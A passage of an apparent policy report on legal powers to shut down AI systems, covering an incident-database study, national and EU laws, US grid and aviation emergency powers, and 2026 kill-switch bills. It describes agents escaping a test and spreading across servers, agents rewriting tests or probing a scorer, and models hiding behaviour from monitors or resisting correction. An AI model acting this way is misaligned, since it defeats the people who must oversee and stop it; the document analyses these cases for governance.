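Perez settled some disagreements between the two models himself and others with six written rules, and he resolved the rest against his own argument. He fixed the questions before the coding began, but registered the rules for resolving disagreements after both models had finished and he had looked at a preview of 200 incidents. He also rechecked 24 of the harder and more serious cases on which the models agreed, and changed five. That sample can't give an error rate for the whole study, but it shows that two models can make the same mistake.

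### What stopped the systems

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%). The share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, so the result doesn't depend on how Perez resolved the models' disagreements.

The 80% figure depends on which incidents people report. A company that notices a fault and quietly switches the system off may never appear in the database. Some recorded incidents also left little time to intervene. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. The figure therefore does not measure how often attempts to stop AI systems fail.

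Companies themselves decided on 76 of the 241 stops. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch in 2016 because it was posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, while platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops were automatic cutoffs, the type closest to a kill switch.

The 58 agency orders show that governments can sometimes stop AI systems without an AI emergency statute. In 2021, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. It could do this because the company needed a permit to operate, whereas an American frontier developer needs no comparable permit to run its model.

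### Whether authority or technology was missing

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. These proportions vary greatly with the kind of harm and how autonomous the system was.

| Incidents in which the means to stop were missing | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
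|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System with no autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists and researchers documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of suspending it. The Tesla crash is an example of missing technology, because no system could yet detect that hazard in time.

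The total of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, because he thinks the main problem is that platforms have no legal duty to remove the material and victims have no remedy that works across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the lack of a reliable way to screen such content could reclassify all 249 as cases of missing technology. Authority would then be missing in only 257 cases and technology in 375, which would reverse the overall finding. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends on how he classifies these harms, but the change he tests affects only 78 cases and leaves authority in the majority.

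Few deepfakes are emergencies that ministers would need special powers to handle. Where the authority to act is missing, ordinary law can supply it. For example, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown in it makes a valid request.

The 30 agentic systems without the technology to stop them are closer to what an AI emergency statute would cover, but 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. A rule requiring an off switch in every such vehicle would not have prevented the Tesla crash, because the car did not detect the lorry. A frontier developer can usually shut down a model it hosts, so these cases provide little evidence about whether it would need new technology to do so.

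The database contains almost nothing like the test scenario. Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022, a driverless taxi run by Cruise pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok inserted political claims into unrelated answers, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed.

Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Companies and regulators may be more cautious about autonomous systems, or those systems may be more dangerous. The coding cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the judgments about autonomy were among the least reliable.

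### Seven binding provisions among forty

Seven of the survey's forty texts have binding provisions, but that proportion partly reflects the choice of texts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which mainly deal with disclosure and users in distress. About a dozen more are voluntary standards, company policies or political commitments, which could not contain a binding power. All seven texts with binding provisions are among the remaining fifteen or so. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving, so it misses powers like the one that stopped Pony.ai.

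The seven are the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law is about labelling. If a licensee alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The Chinese rules let regulators suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious, but their main purpose is to control content.

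Perez finds that none of the seven gives a full account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may restart. None covers the servers, chips or power supply that AI systems run on. The table sets out the Korean, Vietnamese and European powers. Its last column shows whether each would work in the test scenario if the second cloud firm were in that jurisdiction instead of England.

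| Provision | Who may act | On what finding | What they can require | Test scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | An "emergency shutdown" | Only if the agents endangered people |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI, Article 40 | The Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of the Act | An end to the breach | Probably too slow |
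| Vietnam, Article 12 | The responsible state agency | A serious incident has occurred and action is necessary | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment | Arguable |
| Vietnam, Article 35 | The state AI authority | A system already in use before the law risks serious harm | Suspension or termination | Arguable, for older systems only |
| EU, Article 79 | A national market surveillance authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Compliance, withdrawal or recall | Probably too slow |
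| EU, Article 82 | A national market surveillance authority | A high-risk system obeys the Act but still presents a risk | Measures that remove the risk | Doubtful, because the system may not count as high-risk |
| EU, Article 93 | The European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Yes for sales in the EU, but it would not remove the agents |

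Perez mentions no use of any of these powers. Korea's shutdown provision dates from 2020, but the others are recent. Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026, and the Commission's power over models became available only in August.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

The older Korean law comes closest to an emergency order in the sense used here. An agency head "may request" that a developer, user or service provider activate an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency does not have to investigate first and can act before anyone is hurt. But there must be an imminent threat to life or body, so the power would not cover agents that were only copying themselves between servers.

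The law does not require anyone to build a shutdown mechanism, though the Minister of Science and ICT can publish standards for one and recommend that companies adopt them. An agency could therefore order a shutdown that a company has no ready way to carry out. Perez adds that the power is spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated body to use it, and he finds it "hard to see how it could meet an actual emergency".

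The AI law that took effect in January 2026 did little to fix this. It requires operators to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and providers of high-impact AI to assign people to oversee it, but it does not expressly require that anyone be able to shut a system down. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research into how to implement such shutdowns. The minister can now order an end to violations, but only after an investigation, and the fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

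### Vietnam's power to suspend

Perez thinks Vietnam assigns responsibility for stopping AI more completely than any other country in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Businesses that deploy the system must record the incident and help. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence*, reports go through a national portal. The state agency can order a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act, which is an advantage over Article 79 of the EU law.

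The agency can act on risk alone only against systems that were already running when the law took effect, and only until their extra time to comply runs out. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 March 2027 for most systems and 1 September 2027 for those in health, education and finance. For a system launched since March 2026, the agency has to rely on Article 12 and show that a serious incident has occurred. This limit is odd, because a new frontier model is more likely than an old system to behave in ways nobody has seen before.

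Baker McKenzie also finds the law vague in places and expects the government to clarify it. In the test scenario, the agency would have to decide whether an escape that caused no damage was a serious incident, and whether an order to suspend an "AI system" applied to a cloud firm hosting it unwillingly.

### The EU's stop button and market powers

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment and critical infrastructure, to include a stop button. A business using such a system must suspend it if the business has reason to think that normal use presents a risk. The Act sets out public powers in a separate part of the law, and no public authority will be able to order anyone to press the button, even once the high-risk duties apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

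Authorities instead have powers over products on the market. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, usually within 15 working days. If the company doesn't act, the authority imposes its own restrictions. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but it can only follow an evaluation and would probably come too late in an emergency measured in hours.

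The Commission's power over general-purpose models is the most relevant to a frontier developer. Article 93 calls the Commission's order a "request", but a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer in the test scenario earns at least $12 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be at least $360 million, which equals 18 days of the $20 million daily penalty in the American AI Kill Switch Act. If the developer obeyed, it could still run the model outside the EU.

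The Commission also has to learn that something has gone wrong. LawAI notes that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and never adapted to general-purpose models. It covers deaths and serious injuries, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only the last of these could plausibly describe the attack on Hugging Face.

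The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fits the test scenario better because it lists loss of control as a risk. Companies that sign it agree to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

### An emergency power or duties set in advance

Korea lets officials order a shutdown but does not require companies to be able to carry one out. The EU requires that certain systems can be interrupted but gives officials no power to interrupt them. A legislature that passed only an emergency power or only a technical duty could leave one of these gaps. Perez recommends both, along with the power to give orders to infrastructure companies and enforceable access to evidence.

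Requirements that companies be able to shut down their own AI systems may be easier to pass. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212) was introduced to the Montana Senate*, the Montana bill was meant to limit government restrictions on computing. Yet, as introduced, it would have required companies that use AI to manage critical infrastructure to be able to shut the AI down and return control to people. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further for frontier models. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

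Some researchers propose building the control into the chips, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. Officials would then not have to reach the operator during a crisis. But an administrative mistake could halt lawful services, and whoever decided on renewals would still need reliable evidence. Attackers could also target any shutdown mechanism, so Perez wants systems to verify that a stop command comes from someone entitled to give it.

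Requiring developers to be able to shut down a model would not have helped much in July 2026, because OpenAI already had that ability but had not recognised the agents as its own. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes registering frontier models and giving autonomous agents a registered identity. If the escaped agents had still carried such an identity, Hugging Face might have traced them sooner. Registering models could also let regulators stop one by suspending its registration, much as California suspended Pony.ai's permit.

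The incident data support technical duties for vehicles and robots, and ordinary legal remedies for deepfakes and biased software. They are less informative about a frontier developer that can stop its model but refuses. The closest evidence is the 340 incidents in which someone could have stopped a system but did not. Perez's rules place many of the doubtful cases in this group, including companies that had the technical means to stop a system but no legal duty to use them. A binding order might have changed those companies' decisions, whereas a technical duty would not have.

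## Emergency statutes for single industries as models

American law already contains emergency powers written for single industries. The power over the electricity grid is closest in purpose to an AI emergency statute, since Congress created it in 2015 partly to deal with cyberattacks. Aviation's emergency powers have a much longer record of use, including the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020.

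### The grid security emergency

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders once the president has identified a "grid security emergency" in writing. The term covers significant harm to the reliability of critical parts of the grid, or imminent danger of such harm, from any of three causes: a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm set off by the sun, or a direct physical attack.

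Neither a hurricane nor a faulty software update that accidentally caused a blackout would qualify. An AI agent that broke into a power company's control systems without a person directing it would be a harder case, because lawyers could dispute whether the act was "malicious." The agents in the test scenario do not threaten the grid, so the section would not cover them.

After the president's determination, the secretary may order any measures "necessary in the judgment of the Secretary" to protect or restore reliability, with or without notice or a hearing. The secretary can issue these orders to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. A large data centre is arguably a user, so if AI agents were attacking the grid from one, the secretary might be able to make it stop drawing power. Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the industry, other agencies,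 Canada and Mexico as far as the urgency allows. The president must promptly send the determination and its justification to the relevant committees of Congress.

An order expires after at most 15 days. The secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, and each renewal needs a new written determination from the president. Congress does not vote on renewals, and the section sets no limit on their number.

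If a company prudently spends a substantial amount obeying an order and cannot reasonably recover it through its normal prices, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must set up a way for it to do so, probably a charge on customers. If an order protects the power supply of a critical defence facility, the facility's owner or operator pays. A company that breaks the Federal Power Act's rules because it obeyed an order has not committed a violation, unless it was grossly negligent. It gets similar protection from environmental law. The section gives no general immunity from customers' lawsuits.

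Section 215A expressly does not require anyone to share information about critical electric infrastructure with the government. The Energy Department can manage without the power to demand this information because power companies must report serious disturbances under other rules. The section does require officials, where practicable, to give a company's key staff temporary access to classified information about the threat. Anthropic seems to have received no comparable access in June 2026.

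The department's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, let a company ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The company can also ask for the order to end if it shows that the emergency is over and that it has done enough of what the order required. The secretary alone decides whether to suspend the order in the meantime. A company must ask the department for a rehearing before it can go to court, and the department can take 30 days to answer, so a first order would probably expire before any judge looked at it.

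*Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, a 2018 study from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, calls the section's powers "vast", but no president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so they are untested.

### The older power over electricity

The Department of Energy describes section 215A as a supplement to its existing authority, which includes section 202(c) of the same Act. Section 202(c) dates from 1935 and can be used under much looser conditions. It lets the department order temporary changes to the generation and transmission of electricity in an emergency caused by a shortage or by "other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 39 events since 2000 in which the department has used section 202(c), 23 of which began in 2025 or 2026.

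Most of the events were storms or heat waves, but since May 2025 the department has also used section 202(c) to stop seven power plants from retiring, apparently without a request from the grid operators. State and federal regulators had already decided that the grid did not need one of them, the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, a 2026 article in the Michigan Law Review. In September 2026, about 16 months after the department first ordered the plant to stay open, a federal appeals court in Washington vacated the department's order. The court held that the department can use the power only when a risk to the grid calls for an immediate response from the department in particular.

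Officials have often used the loosely worded section 202(c) but apparently never the more precise section 215A. There may not have been an attack serious enough to invoke section 215A, so its disuse does not show that its definition is too narrow. The use of section 202(c) is also weak evidence about shutdowns, because the Congressional Research Service found no order since 2000 that made a generator reduce its output or stop. Almost all of the orders were meant to keep electricity flowing.

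### Aviation's emergency orders and their review

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an emergency order without the president's permission. Under the U.S. Code, its administrator need only be "of the opinion" that an emergency related to air safety requires immediate action. The agency must then immediately begin a proceeding on the emergency. This standard is broad enough to cover problems unrelated to defective aircraft. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025) ended limits on the use of American airspace that the agency had imposed that November, when air traffic control was short of staff.

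The FAA can also suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, airlines and manufacturers need, and here the certificate holder can get a fast outside review. The U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020) lets the holder appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, which normally suspends the FAA's order. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once, but the holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether an emergency exists. The NTSB must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the order is suspended while the appeal continues. The NTSB must decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

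This review is narrow. The NTSB's judge holds no hearing on whether there is an emergency. The 2010 version of the rule, *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also required the judge to assume that the FAA's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they justified acting immediately. The fast review does not cover orders that ground a whole type of aircraft under the general emergency power. An airline that objects to such an order has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court, which has no deadline for ruling.

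Emergency orders for railways have a different safeguard. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* provision, the order must state the standards and procedures for obtaining relief from it.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | When the order ends | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, section 215A | The president, then the energy secretary | An attack or solar storm that seriously threatens the grid | After 15 days, unless renewed | A court, after a request for rehearing |
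| Aviation, general order | The FAA | An emergency in air safety | When the FAA rescinds it | A federal appeals court, with no deadline |
| Aviation, certificate order | The FAA | Safety requires action against a certificate at once | Depends on the order and any appeal | The NTSB, within 5 days on the emergency and 60 on the appeal |
| Railways | The transportation secretary | An unsafe condition or practice causes an emergency | After 30 days if a requested review is unfinished, unless the secretary finds in writing that the emergency continues | A formal administrative hearing |

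### The grounding of the 737 MAX

A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Two days later the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency had no basis for grounding the aircraft (*The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, The Regulatory Review, 2019). He grounded it the next day. By then Canada and some 40 other countries had barred the plane (Miller and Gillies, *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*, Associated Press, 2019).

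Elwell set out his evidence in the FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Investigators had learned from the wreckage how the Ethiopian plane was configured just after takeoff, and they had better satellite data on its flight path. This evidence indicated "some similarities" between the crashes, which warranted investigating a possible shared cause. The order identified no defect in the plane. An emergency agency can therefore act on a reasonable suspicion, although the FAA did so here only after 346 deaths. In 2013, it had grounded Boeing's 787 after battery failures on two planes, though nobody had died.

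The order let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Airlines could get permits to fly without passengers for storage, repairs or testing, and experimental certificates were available for work on design changes. Perez distinguishes simple stops, such as the red button on an escalator, from shutdowns that have to follow a sequence, as in a chemical plant. An order to shut down a widely used AI model would often need a sequence too. A hospital might need an hour to move to a backup, and the developer's engineers would need to keep running the model privately to find the fault. The June order to Anthropic made no such allowance.

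The grounding lasted 20 months, and the FAA refused to set a target date for lifting it. According to FAA updates (2021), the agency's pilots and engineers completed three days of test flights on 1 July 2020. In August the agency published the proposed design changes and gave the public 45 days to comment. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union joined a nine-day evaluation of pilot training.

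On 18 November 2020 the FAA rescinded the emergency order and issued an airworthiness directive, an ordinary safety rule for a type of aircraft. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that the directive would replace the emergency order for planes already in the American fleet, and that airlines had to make the corrections before flying them again. Pilots also needed new training, and the FAA planned to review in person each plane built during the grounding. Other countries decided for themselves when the plane could return.

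### What an AI statute could copy

Section 215A's definition is a good model for a trigger because it specifies the kind of event and harm involved. A court could check either one, which is much harder when the trigger is only "national security". An AI version would have to specify different events, and loss of control is harder to define than a physical attack.

Aviation's timetable for review would also work for an AI developer. Anthropic received its written order on the evening of 12 June 2026. Under the same deadlines, it would have had until the evening of 14 June to petition, and a ruling would have been due by 19 June, 12 days before Fable 5 returned. But Anthropic mainly disputed the facts about the jailbreak, and a reviewer who had to assume the government's facts were true could not have considered its argument. An AI statute should let the reviewer examine the technical evidence,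 even if that takes a few days longer.

A 15-day limit would have ended the order to Anthropic on 27 June unless the president had renewed it. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, so one renewal would have been enough to keep them in force until then. But the government would have had to explain in writing, after two weeks of talks, why the danger continued.

The railway rule on relief would help fill the gap Perez identifies on restarting AI systems. An AI order could state what the developer must show, for example that it has found every copy of the escaped agents. If the problem lasted longer, officials could follow the FAA and replace the emergency order with an ordinary rule after public comment. But the FAA's pace would be ruinous for a developer, because few models are still at the frontier after 20 months.

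The 737 MAX also shows the limits of relying on an expert agency. The FAA knew the aircraft better than most of the governments that grounded it first, but it had also certified the design, so grounding the plane meant doubting its own work. An AI agency that had tested a model and praised its safeguards might hesitate to act against it for the same reason.

### Where the comparison fails

The FAA could ground the Boeing 737 MAX with an order naming two aircraft models. Fewer than 400 were in service worldwide, all of them registered, and an airline could hardly fly one in secret. An order to switch off a hosted AI model is about as easy to describe and check. But model weights, unlike aircraft, can be copied quickly, and once somebody has copied them, officials no longer know how many copies exist or who should receive the order.

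Officials also had evidence about the crashes from outside Boeing, including the wreckage and satellite data, while in the test scenario all the evidence is in the developer's logs. The FAA had its own certification records on the plane, but an AI agency may have no earlier records on a model unless the developer volunteered it for testing.

A regulator may lack full information even about a company it has long overseen. In October 2019 Boeing gave the Transportation Department instant messages between two employees about their dealings with the FAA during the plane's original certification. Boeing said it had found the messages some months earlier, and the FAA said it was disappointed that the company had not handed them over immediately.

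Licensing makes emergency orders easier to enforce. Under the MAX order, small businesses faced fines of up to $13,333 a flight. Fines of that size would hardly deter a large company, but an airline that disobeyed could also lose the certificate it needs to operate. An American AI developer has no such licence, so an AI statute has to rely on much larger fines or on orders to the cloud providers that host the model. Section 215A's method of paying for compliance also depends on regulation, because the Commission already oversees much of what power companies charge. No agency sets an AI developer's prices, and most of the developer's loss would be missed sales, which the section does not count as a cost of complying.

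Congress could fill some of these gaps by requiring developers to register frontier models and give an agency regular access to them. That would be ordinary regulation, and it would have to be in place well before an emergency. The FAA needed only a day to reverse its position on grounding the Boeing 737 MAX because it already supervised airlines, aircraft and pilots.

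## What would trigger an emergency order

None of the five American and British proposals of 2026 with a known trigger would clearly authorize an emergency order in the test scenario. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, because loss of control can justify an order even if nobody has been harmed. But the act excludes testing, and the agents in the scenario escaped from a test. Its main rival in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, has no such exclusion in its emergency power, but officials would have to find a risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

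### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current U.S. cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, but exempts those that offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

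The revenue test has a gap for new companies. A young company whose first successful model went on sale in January would have earned nothing from it in the previous year, so the emergency power would not reach the company until the following January. The developer in the test scenario takes in $500 million about every two weeks, but if it launched its model this year and has no other large product, the bill does not cover it. An order could seemingly reach an established company's new models without this delay, because one older model that sold well would make it a covered company.

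The homeland security secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Under the bill's text, any of these counts, provided it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
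- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's four examples of loss of control are a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and getting unauthorized access to its own weights. These are only examples, so almost any unintended goal could qualify.

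The bill was still in committee in late November and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will have large Democratic majorities, but sponsors may need two-thirds of each house to override a veto, because President Trump opposes binding AI regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract a supermajority in Congress.

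### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) in the U.S. House with four cosponsors. Most of the bill concerns safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and its heavier duties fall on the largest companies. The emergency power in section 8 applies more broadly, to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, even if they have earned no money.

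The commerce secretary may restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

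- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The word "imminent" may restrict the secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so only the risk must be present or impending. The secretary could argue that a model poses a serious danger today even if nobody is likely to die for months. A judge might still give "imminent" its everyday meaning.

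According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to Politico coverage cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The roundup lists no new emergency trigger among her changes.

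### Other proposals in America and Britain

In October 2026 Anthropic was privately offering members of Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a trigger close to the FRONTIER Act's. An order would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model.

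Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban instead of an emergency power. They announced in September that they would introduce a bill to ban developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a summary of the bill defined this as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the American government.

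Two proposals from November still lack statutory wording. On 19 November, Beyer's office announced an outline of a SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. California's administration recommended a state shutdown power, but the legislature would have to write the trigger. Legislators might start from SB 53's definition of a catastrophic incident, which depends largely on deaths and losses.

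Under Alex Sobel's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the trigger is a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backs the amendment, said it would also help if the government had "reason to believe" that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. On his reading, "catastrophic risk" covers a suspicion about a research project as well as a cyberattack in progress. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, but the government had not endorsed it. In September the government rejected a separate kill-switch amendment from Lord Clement-Jones.

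### What each kind of trigger gets wrong

These texts use four kinds of trigger, each of which tends to fail in a different way: harm that has happened, observed behaviour, measured capability, and an official's judgement of risk.

A trigger based on harm already done, such as deaths or losses, is the hardest to abuse because outsiders can check it. But officials may have to wait until the worst has happened before they can act. The July attack probably would not have met the Kill Switch Act's $100 million harm trigger. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* says Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. Even when losses are large, accountants may need weeks to total them, and an AI company can dispute how much of the damage its system caused.

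If observed behaviour can trigger an order, officials can act before anyone is hurt, but they will see many false alarms. A programming agent that can't make its code pass a set of tests sometimes rewrites the tests instead. This meets the Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control, because the agent is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. An order must be proportionate to the incident, so the secretary could not lawfully shut down a major model over this. But a hostile official could always find an incident to open a case with.

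Behaviour triggers also give developers a reason not to monitor their agents closely, because a company that does will find more covered incidents than one that barely monitors them. The concealment trigger has a related problem, since people only learn about attempts at concealment that fail. A developer could also train its models against the behaviour its monitors detect, which might make the models safer or only better at hiding that behaviour.

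**Measured capability.** A capability trigger lets a government act earlier than the other triggers do, before a model has caused any harm. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took this approach in the outline he published on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models, and the government could block models that independent testing showed to be unsafe.

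Capability is hard to use as a trigger because the measured level depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer that wants a low score can give the model fewer tools or less time, and some models behave differently when they are being tested. The Sanders–Casar definition is also too vague to measure. AI systems already outperform people at some tasks and fail at others, so nobody could apply the definition without first deciding which tasks count and how good the humans in the comparison must be. A dangerous capability is also not an emergency in itself. A model that could design a weapon may need regulation more than an emergency order if its developer restricts access to it and monitors it closely.

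A trigger based on **an official's judgement of risk** can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, but it is also the easiest to abuse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, particularly on emergency shutdowns. But he accepts that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit the Act's shutdown power, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily misuse it.

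In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing any specific finding. The FRONTIER Act would at least have required the commerce secretary to connect the Fable 5 jailbreak to mass casualties or to damage above $1 billion. The secretary would also have had to show that Fable 5 gave help with a cyber weapon that was "not publicly available". Anthropic could have answered that several less capable models found the same flaws, but that might not have been enough. The bill excludes information available elsewhere only if the other source is something "other than a foundation model", and most of Fable 5's competitors are foundation models.

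A trigger based on judgement can also be too demanding. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI models, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for tools to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If a secretary could rely on the broad reading of "imminent", the timing would be less of a problem than Fathom suggests, but the required scale of harm would still be a problem. The secretary could not use the emergency power against a developer with plainly inadequate safeguards until somebody could connect those safeguards to a foreseeable disaster.

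The Kill Switch Act gives officials less discretion, but someone still has to decide what a system's "goal" was and whether its developer intended it. For example, when the agents investigated OpenAI's automated scorer in July, OpenAI could have said they were pursuing the goal it had set, a high score, in a way it had not expected.

### The test scenario under each text

| Proposal | Kind of trigger | What must be shown | Does the test scenario meet it? |
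|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Harm done or observed behaviour | A listed incident has occurred outside structured testing | Arguable: the agents are out of control, but they came from a test |
| FRONTIER Act | Official judgement | A present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Arguable: the agents have evaded control, but nothing yet shows a risk on that scale |
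| Anthropic's draft | Official judgement, which a judge must accept | An imminent risk on the same scale | Doubtful: a judge would have little evidence of scale |
| Sobel's amendment | Official judgement | A "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security | Arguable, depending on what the English servers run |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Measured capability | The model counts as superintelligence | Not because of the escape; only if the model is capable enough |
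| SAFE AI Act outline | No statutory wording | Not settled | Unknown |
| California's recommendations | No statutory wording | Not settled | Unknown |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary's main difficulty would be showing the scale of the danger. The secretary would know that agents were active on two companies' servers, and could infer that they might reach a hospital or a bank. But the bill requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the developer, which has all the evidence, could say that its agents were harmlessly collecting test answers. The secretary's case would be much stronger if the developer admitted that it didn't know what the agents were doing, so a cautious developer might tell the government as little as possible.

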